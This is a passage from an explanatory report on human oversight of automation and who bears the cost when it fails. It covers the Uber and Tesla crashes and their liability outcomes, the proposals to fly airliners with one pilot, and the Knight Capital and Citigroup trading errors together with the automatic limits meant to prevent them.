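The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software controlled the car. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the number of people in each test car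 from two to one.

The Board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by a cell phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency. An attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a machine that nearly always got it right, and did little to make sure that person was paying attention. Mammogram readers face much the same problem, as do airline pilots (see the next section).

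Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offense, and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. As Vasquez's employer, it would have had trouble denying liability for an employee's negligence. The safety driver protected the company from criminal blame much more than from having to pay compensation.

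### Why people blame the operator

Tempe is now a standard example of Madeleine Clare Elish's moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that in automated systems, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology. This happens because control has moved to the machine, or to the many people who designed and maintain it, while people still tend to hold whoever was at the controls responsible.

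One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators made the accident worse by acting on what they thought was happening, and early accounts put much of the blame on human error. The operators would probably have acted differently if they had known the valve was open.

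In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested how the public assigns blame. They described fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. One was the main driver and the other was supposed to step in. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

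When a supervised system crashes, both the software and the driver have usually made a mistake, because the software did something wrong and the driver didn't correct it. Awad and colleagues therefore worried that juries would put too little pressure on carmakers to fix their software, and suggested that national rules might do better. The experiment on AI accidents described earlier is consistent with that worry, since mock jurors moved the AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim.

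People in these studies judged short written descriptions. In a real trial, jurors may spend weeks looking at a company's design decisions, and the result can be quite different.

### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot, which is older and simpler than FSD, mainly controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

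McGee settled with the victims separately. The victims' lawyers offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, but Tesla refused (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

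Tesla owed much less in compensation because the jury could also blame the driver, McGee. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, and Tesla owed only $43 million of it. With no driver to blame, Tesla could have owed nearly all of it. But the punitive damages cost Tesla more than twice what it had saved. Florida generally doesn't allow companies to insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, so Tesla would have to pay these itself.

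According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the Tesla lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The camera would have strengthened human oversight, and the block would have kept Autopilot off roads where a lapse was especially dangerous.

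Tesla's cars already checked on drivers to some extent. Autopilot sounded a warning when McGee stopped paying attention, and if he ignored it, the system shut off with a "strikeout". Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash. Each time, he could turn Autopilot back on by shifting into park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

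The strikeouts are the strongest part of the case against Tesla. A carmaker can reasonably assume that most drivers will watch the road, but it has much less reason to assume this of a driver whose car has repeatedly recorded them not watching.

Tesla argues that McGee deserves all the blame. The Chamber's brief points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also warns that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding a safety feature and then not adding more. That warning has some merit, since a company that sold the same car without Autopilot would have had nothing to defend. But a driver without Autopilot also has less reason to think it is safe to look for a phone.

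The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members write nearly 63% of US property and casualty insurance, joined the Chamber's brief. Its members insure businesses as well as drivers, and the association says it wants product liability to be predictable, although companies that insure drivers might be expected to welcome a verdict that makes carmakers pay more.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share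 of the compensation. That cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. A Florida bill to restrict such lawsuits died in committee in March, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

Meanwhile, Tesla seems more willing to settle, at least in some cases. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September. Settlements compensate victims but rarely reveal as much as a trial would about how a company supervised its drivers.

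### Britain's alternative

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the decision about blame away from juries in many cases. A car counts as self-driving under the Act only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. Systems like FSD (Supervised) depend on that monitoring, so they don't qualify, and their drivers remain responsible in the ordinary way.

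If the government authorizes a car as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for offenses, such as speeding or dangerous driving, that result from how the car drives itself. The user-in-charge is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and must take over when the car signals. The car must give enough warning, and the user loses the immunity if they don't respond in time.

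That handover is the weakest point, since a person who has been reading a book may need time to understand what is happening on the road. But the Act at least avoids making someone responsible for a decision they had no chance to review. It also restricts companies from marketing unauthorized cars as self-driving, which would have been relevant to the argument in Miami about the name "Autopilot".

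An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer, which has more money and expertise, takes on that dispute. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how often insurers will recover anything or how premiums will respond.

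### When a carmaker gains by removing the driver

A carmaker that keeps a supervising driver pays only part of the cost of each crash. Without the driver it pays for nearly everything that is the car's fault. If crashes are equally costly either way, removing the driver reduces the company's liability only when

crash rate without driver < company's share of fault × crash rate with driver

Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance. A supervised system that is twice as safe would have 50, and a driverless one that matches Waymo's record would have about 10. If the company bears a third of the fault for crashes under supervision, as Tesla did in Miami, it is liable for the equivalent of about 17 crashes, compared with about 10 if it removes the driver and bears all the fault. But most crashes never reach a jury, and the driver's insurer pays for them. If the company's average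 share is only 5%, it is liable for the equivalent of 2.5 crashes with the supervised system, and removing the driver would quadruple its liability while preventing 40 crashes.

These figures combine different companies, roads and measures of a crash, so they only illustrate the incentive. But they suggest a carmaker could have a financial reason to keep a driver even when the car would be safer without one. Verdicts like the one in Miami weaken that reason by making the supervised system more expensive for the company. The company could respond by monitoring drivers properly, or by building a car good enough to drive without them.

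Wages pull in the other direction for taxis. A robotaxi company has to pay a safety driver, whereas someone who buys a Tesla supervises it for free and pays for the insurance too. On the Arizona quote, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year with FSD pays $600 in mileage charges to cover crashes that the software may cause. If Tesla took over that cost, it would use up about half of the $1,188 a year that the owner pays for the software. (The true figure would be lower, because Lemonade's charge also covers its own expenses and probably some damage to the owner's car.)

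Some companies have been willing to accept liability anyway. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars were in autonomous mode, though it had no such cars to sell at the time. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla won't be able to argue after a crash that the passenger should have braked. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

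## Airline autopilots and the proposal to fly with one pilot

Airliners have flown mostly on autopilot for decades, yet they still carry at least two pilots. Automation has removed people from the cockpit before. A long-distance airliner of the 1950s might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better electronics replaced the navigator and the radio operator. Flight engineers began to disappear in the 1980s, after a US presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely with two pilots.

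Some manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone while the other sleeps, and perhaps later to have only one pilot on board.

### What the crew still does

An autopilot follows a route the crew has entered, holding the plane's course and height while another system controls the engines. At airports with the right equipment, it can also land the plane in fog. Pilots usually fly the takeoff and most landings by hand. They also agree route changes with air traffic control, steer around storms and decide where to go if something breaks.

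One pilot flies while the other monitors, so the second pilot checks both the autopilot and the first pilot. EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. US airlines also need at least two.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but designers also make mistakes. They also leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for rare faults, which people do badly after about half an hour. When a fault occurs, the operator has to take over with skills that have faded from lack of use, in a situation that probably demands more skill than usual.

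Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. An organization that looks only at its claims record would spend the least on training for those systems, because the training rarely seems to prevent anything.

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of this in 2014 by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switching off some of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. The study was small, like the one of Polish colonoscopists, but it suggests that pilots' mental skills may fade before their manual skills do.

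### One pilot in cruise

Airlines carry three or four pilots on long flights so they can take turns resting. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots would be enough. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing, but during the cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that pilots could organize their time in the cockpit better.

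A further step would be to have one pilot for the whole flight. The UK's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI, 2021) cites Airbus's former technology chief, Paul Eremenko, as saying openly that the company was developing technology for this. It also cites a NASA research director, Thomas Edwards, who wondered whether flying with one pilot was just a step towards flying with none.

EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot during cruise could be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that nobody can currently show that it is as safe. The table lists some of the second pilot's jobs and the problems they found with the substitutes.

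| Second pilot's job | Possible substitute | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the other pilot is ill | Cameras, eye trackers, heart monitors | Less accurate than a colleague, who takes about 90 seconds on average |
| Check the other pilot's decisions | Software for predictable tasks, self-checks for the rest | People are bad at spotting their own errors |
| Help in an emergency | Wake the sleeping pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |
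| Cover for a toilet break | None | The shift lasts 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go about every two hours |

In one simulated flight, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together. The trial procedures barred pilots from helping for 15 minutes after waking. Most found this hard to obey, and a captain would probably ignore the rule during an engine failure.

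Some results were more favorable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, although that pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiments were small, and manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned to use. The study therefore shows that the case for one-pilot cruise is unproven, not that one-pilot cruise is dangerous.

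Sudden, complete incapacitation is rare. Rutten and colleagues put the probability at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is per hour of flight, the only pilot at the controls would collapse in two or three of every million 150-minute shifts. The autopilot would probably keep the plane level until the other pilot took over, so few of these collapses would end in a crash unless something else went wrong.

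Fatigue is a more common problem, and both sides cite it. *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l’alerte des cockpits* (Brémont, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of about 7,200 European pilots surveyed said they had briefly nodded off in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Planned sleep might reduce this. But suppose each of two pilots is asleep for one second in every 1,000. If their lapses are independent, both are asleep for one second in a million, so a lone pilot who sleeps just as often leaves the plane unwatched 1,000 times as much. The true difference is smaller, because lapses by two tired pilots on the same night flight aren't independent. Better rest would still have to reduce lapses a great deal to make up for the loss of the second pilot.

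EASA accepted the study's conclusion and now wants manufacturers to prove new "smart cockpit" technology on flights with two pilots first. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had moved its decision back from 2027. Work on the technology continues, and Ryan (2026) described in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* the agency's move toward specific requirements for cockpit AI in September.

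### Where the savings would come from

The best-known estimate of the savings comes from the Swiss bank UBS, which calculated in 2017 that pilotless aircraft could be worth $35 billion a year. Grams luftfartsblogg's *Pilotless Commercial Aircraft* (2019) gives a breakdown:

| Saving | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 26 |
| Business jet pilots | 3 |
| Civil helicopter pilots | 2.1 |
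| Insurance premiums and other savings | 3 |
| More efficient flights | 1 |

*1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft* (Nusca, 2017) attributes an item of the same size to training costs, so the $3 billion probably combines training with insurance. Insurance is therefore at most about 9% of the total, compared with 89% for pilots.

The estimate is for planes with no pilots, so it greatly overstates what airlines would gain from using one pilot during cruise. According to Business Jet Traveler's *UBS*, UBS also thought the technology could be ready by 2025, which was optimistic.

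Rutten and colleagues examined each of an airline's costs, including insurance, and expected that having one pilot at the controls during cruise would change hardly any of them except training, which would cost slightly more. Airlines would also pay for the new cockpit systems. The researchers assumed regulators would keep the present limits on how long pilots can work. Two pilots can replace three or four on a long flight only if regulators let them stay on duty longer, so the financial case depends on relaxing rules meant to prevent fatigue.

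### Flights that crews saved and lost

On November 4, 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an A380, blew apart shortly after takeoff from Singapore, and the debris cut through wiring, fuel and hydraulic systems. The plane's computers displayed dozens of fault messages, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures. They decided against the fuel transfers recommended in some of the messages because they doubted that the damaged pipes would hold. All 469 people on board survived. Five pilots were in the cockpit because two were there to carry out checks, so the flight is better evidence for having extra pilots than for having exactly two.

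US Airways flight 1549 is a closer test of whether one pilot is enough. On January 15, 2009, birds disabled both engines of an A320 soon after it left New York. The pilots had about three and a half minutes. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls and chose to land on the Hudson River while First Officer Jeffrey Skiles tried to restart the engines. All 155 people on board survived. One person could perhaps have done both jobs, but not easily. Fortune (2022) reported that the pilots' federation IFALPA later told the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, that no alternative had yet proved safer than having another trained and rested pilot in the cockpit.

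The best-known case on the other side happened the same year. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. One pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and neither recognized what was happening. The captain returned after about a minute and a half but couldn't work it out either. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, which is close to what Bainbridge had warned about.

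This crash is evidence against relying on a second pilot, since two were in their seats and neither corrected the error. But it is stronger evidence against one-pilot cruise, because a pilot who might need 15 minutes to recover from sleep can't help in an emergency that lasts four minutes. Software that recognized the bad speed readings and held the plane level would have been a better remedy than more confused pilots.

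Automation can also cause the emergency. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both crews tried to counteract it but could not regain control, and 346 people died. Boeing had relied on pilots to recognize such a fault and correct it within seconds, even though it had left MCAS out of their manuals.

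The Lion Air plane had suffered the same fault on a flight the evening before. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim (the motor that MCAS was using) and flew on to Jakarta. Their report to the mechanics left out the most important details, including the switches they had used, and another crew took off in the plane the next morning.

### Rescues without a claim

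The crew that landed safely in Jakarta had prevented a disaster, but there was no crash for an insurer to pay for. Even famous rescues appear in claims files as losses, with a wrecked Airbus for flight 1549 and a repair reported at about A$139 million for Qantas 32. The files don't show the claims that insurers avoided because the hundreds of people on the two planes survived.

Crews handle ordinary malfunctions far more often. A working group of US regulators and the aviation industry reported in 2013 that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. In 2019, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA applied that rate to the roughly 244 million jet flights made worldwide between 2007 and 2016. They assumed that human error contributed to 80% of the 388 accidents in that period, and calculated that crews had managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving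 human error.

Nobody knows how many of these malfunctions would have ended in a crash without the second pilot. Most are minor, and a lone pilot or a computer could deal with many of them, so the ratio doesn't measure how many crashes the second pilot prevented.

It is possible to work out how large the number would have to be for the second pilot to pay for themselves. Suppose a crash costs insurers $500 million and a second pilot costs $400 a flight. The break-even point is

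$500 million ÷ $400 = 1.25 million flights per crash prevented

With malfunctions on 20% of flights, second pilots would have to prevent one crash for every 250,000 malfunctions to pay for themselves. Airlines make about 40 million flights a year, so that would be 32 crashes prevented every year. IATA, the airline trade body, has counted fewer than ten fatal accidents a year in recent years. On these figures, dropping the second pilot could triple the number of fatal crashes and still cost less in claims than it saved in wages.

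Airlines would also lose passengers after a crash, and society values lives at more than the compensation insurers pay. But the calculation shows why an insurance premium, even an accurate one, would be a poor way to decide how many pilots a plane needs. (The section on rare catastrophic failures explains why the premium probably wouldn't be accurate.)

Liability law adds some pressure to keep the second pilot. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must pay up to about $200,000 for a passenger's death or injury even if it wasn't at fault. To avoid paying more, it has to prove that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. That would be harder to prove if the second pilot was asleep, though a regulator's approval would help. The airline couldn't blame the lone pilot, who is its employee, the way a carmaker can blame a driver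 who is its customer.

### What insurers charge for a second pilot

Airlines have to carry two pilots, so we can't tell from their premiums how much the second pilot is worth to an insurer. Small business jets are more informative because many can legally fly with one pilot.

Stuart Hope, an aviation insurance broker, writes that insurers give a "substantial premium reduction" to a jet that always flies with two fully qualified pilots. The discount is for having a competent reviewer, so most policies require both pilots to complete training every year. Owners who want a companion in the right-hand seat only for emergencies may find it cheaper to pay the higher single-pilot premium than to train the companion.

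The broker AssuredPartners says in *Flying a Single Pilot Jet with a Dual Crew* that a copilot who will handle the controls needs training on that specific aircraft. In a separate guide, it says underwriters often ask how much a pilot has flown in the past year and the past 90 days. Some insurers offer lower policy limits for turbine aircraft flown by one pilot, and some refuse to cover the more expensive ones.

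The accident figures behind this caution are mixed. AssuredPartners cites an older study in which Cessna Citation jets had 2.7 times as many accidents with one pilot as with two, and up to 3.7 times as many fatal ones. Other studies found little difference. People who fly alone are also more likely to be owners than full-time professionals, so some of the gap probably comes from differences between the pilots rather than their number. Insurers have kept the discount anyway, which suggests they will pay for human review on fairly weak evidence when one bad crash could cost them a great deal.

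Aircraft insurers seem less willing to give discounts for automation. Garmin's Emergency Autoland can choose an airport, fly there and land without a pilot, and passengers can start it with a button. AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland* found that insurers weren't offering discounts for the system because they were raising prices and had no need to. NBAA (2020), a business aviation association, reported that by 2018 aircraft insurers were losing 15 cents on every dollar they collected and a third had left the market.

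According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), more than 2,000 aircraft now have Emergency Autoland, but it was not used in a real emergency until December 20, 2025. A King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the system took over and landed the plane near Denver. Both pilots were conscious but chose to let it finish because of the surrounding mountains, cloud and ice. The landing is a good sign for the technology, but a single emergency gives actuaries little data for estimating risk.

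In Corporate Jet Investor's *Insurance costs flattening, but still hard for older pilots and aircraft*, a broker named Guelich said that insurers' conditions had never prevented a loss. Guelich may be right, but an accident prevented by a condition would leave no claim as evidence.

### Insurers on planes without pilots

Insurers have published little about flying with one pilot during cruise, but more about flying with none. *Would aviation underwriters suffer fewer losses if aircraft did not have pilots?*, Suzanne Bazire's report for the UK's Society of Underwriting Professionals, argues that they would. Bazire is an insurance broker and a trained commercial pilot. *Aircraft safety to improve with pilots out of the equation* (Olano, 2021) reports Bazire's view that pilots are responsible for 70% to 80% of accidents, and that removing them would make flying safer and improve insurers' results.

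The 70% to 80% figure counts only the flights that crashed and leaves out the malfunctions that crews handled safely, so it can't show whether planes would crash less often without crews. Bazire also expected premiums to rise while underwriters learned about the technology. An airline that removed its pilots early might pay more for insurance, even if it turned out to be safer.

The International Underwriting Association, which represents London insurers, says its members already cover drones. But its director of underwriting, Tom Hughes, warned in CIR Magazine's *IUA pushes for legal clarity on autonomous flight risks* that early accidents could deter insurers from the market. Insurance Times reports that the association wants the law to divide liability clearly among operators, manufacturers and software developers. In April 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended legal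 reforms so that autonomous aircraft can operate as safely as crewed ones, with clear rules on who is liable (*Aviation autonomy final report summary*).

Cargo planes may come first, since they put fewer lives at risk. In November 2023 the US company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small plane often used for freight, for about 12 minutes with nobody on board. Aviation Week reports that a remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away. Chris Proudlove, an underwriter at Global Aerospace, told the law firm Reed Smith that existing policies were currently adequate for new electric aircraft, but that remote piloting might require changes.

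### Who keeps the second pilot

Insurers aren't the reason airliners still have a second pilot. They do favor one in small jets, but the Cessna Citation shows that their preference has little effect on its own. For 40 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempted suitably trained pilots from the two-pilot requirement on some Citations, and insurers' discounts for two-pilot crews didn't stop owners from flying solo. The FAA ended the exemption in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

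The FAA had found "widespread noncompliance" among the companies that trained these pilots, including falsified records. The summary of *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) adds that the accident rate with one pilot was twice the rate with two, and that 13 of 14 training providers lost or were denied their exemptions. Poor training could account for some of the extra accidents. The FAA may still allow these pilots to fly alone again. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency's head is open to another way of permitting it.

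Pilots' unions claim much of the credit for protecting the second pilot in airliners. In *RCO Update*, an article for the US pilots' union ALPA, Francis (2025) quotes the union's president, Jason Ambrosi, as saying that talk of flying an A350 with a reduced crew by 2026 had stalled "after sustained advocacy". The union had persuaded 190 members of the House and 35 senators to sign letters supporting the two-pilot standard. At ICAO's 2025 assembly, supporters of one-pilot cruise didn't submit a paper. In December 2026 cabin crew, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers joined the campaign through the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

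Unions want to protect pilots' jobs, and their lobbying has made the two-pilot rule politically difficult to change. But regulators have the legal power to keep the rule, and EASA had a technical reason to keep it after its own study failed to show that one pilot would be as safe as two during cruise. If a later study did show this, the unions could probably delay one-pilot cruise but would find it harder to block. Insurers would most likely cover whatever the regulators approved, at first for a higher premium.

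EASA's plan to test smart cockpits with two pilots on board could also supply some of the missing evidence. If airlines recorded each time a pilot caught something the new systems had missed, regulators could count these rescues, which insurers never see.

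## Algorithmic trading: automatic limits in place of human approval

Stock traders largely gave up approving individual orders because software can send thousands of them in the time a person takes to read one. A fund that wants a million shares rarely places a single order, because one large order would push up the price. Instead, a person chooses the amount and a strategy, and software splits the purchase into small orders that it spreads over the day. Traders call the whole purchase the parent order and the pieces child orders.

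The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, now considers professional trading without algorithms an exception (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). Firms have replaced human approval with limits that software checks before each order goes out. Knight Capital lost money in 2012, and Citigroup in 2022, because some of these limits were missing.

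### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

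The fault was in code called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used to count the shares traded for each parent order and stop sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

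In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that handled small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages starting on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, where the flag still started Power Peg.

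Power Peg processed 212 customer orders on August 1 and sent out millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Nobody could have approved those trades one at a time. At five seconds each, 4 million approvals would take about 5,600 hours, nearly three years of full-time work. Someone could have reviewed the 212 customer orders in under 20 minutes, but would have found nothing wrong with them. People could have helped at other points.

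| When | What a person could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retest Power Peg after moving the counter | Nobody did |
| From July 27, 2012 | Check that all eight servers had the new code | Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check |
| August 1, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Act on 97 automatic emails reporting "Power Peg disabled" | Staff generally didn't read these messages, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts |
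| After the market opened at 9:30 | Disconnect the system | Staff looked for the fault while it kept trading |

The staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The firm was losing about $10 million a minute on average, so five minutes of diagnosis cost about $50 million.

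The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented this. If the check took $200 of staff time, it would pay for itself by preventing one such loss in 2.3 million installations. Reviewing a software change that affects every later decision is much better value than reviewing each decision, which cost the invented firm in the first section far more than it could save.

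An automatic limit could have contained the damage even if everyone had missed the fault. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their screen didn't show the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. On average, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. A cutoff as high as $100 million would have stopped the system in about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million if losses grew in proportion to positions.

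### Limits, tests and a way to stop everything

The United States already required such a cutoff under the SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look wrong in price or size or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must document these controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

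Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply, and didn't notice the difference. Human review of safeguards can be nominal, just like human review of decisions. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

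European law is more detailed. Each order must stay within limits on its price, value and volume, and firms must limit how many messages they send and how often a strategy can repeat itself. They must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. Their systems must cope with twice the busiest trading of the past six months. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of the algorithms and regular contact with people who know them in detail. Firms must have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders on every exchange.

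ESMA's briefing isn't binding, but it explains how regulators should apply these rules. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, the check that Knight lost when it moved Power Peg's counter. ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can dismiss. A firm can change the limit behind a hard block only after a thorough review that involves its risk and compliance staff.

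ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if software chooses the price, timing or quantity, even when a trader authorizes each order. A US developer of medical software can gain an exemption by keeping a clinician in the process, but a European trading firm gains none by adding a trader who clicks "approve". The trading firm therefore has less reason to set up a nominal review.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

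On May 2, 2022, a person at Citigroup twice approved an order that had been entered by mistake. A trader at its London securities business meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Citigroup's two UK regulators.

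The trader did check the size, but a data feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which seemed right. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken nearly an hour. The warning about the total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, some 3,400 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

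The automatic controls did better, though not well enough.

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before leaving the trader's system | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader canceled | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

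Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the order by value. Citigroup still lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Selling the remaining $24.6 billion at the same rate of loss would have cost more than $800 million.

A hard block on the total value of a basket of shares would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, later set at $4 billion, but the bank didn't extend it to London until 11 days after the mistake. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move, raising the threshold to 15%. Nobody reviewed that change until after the incident.

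The people assigned to watch for such errors missed this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after it was over.

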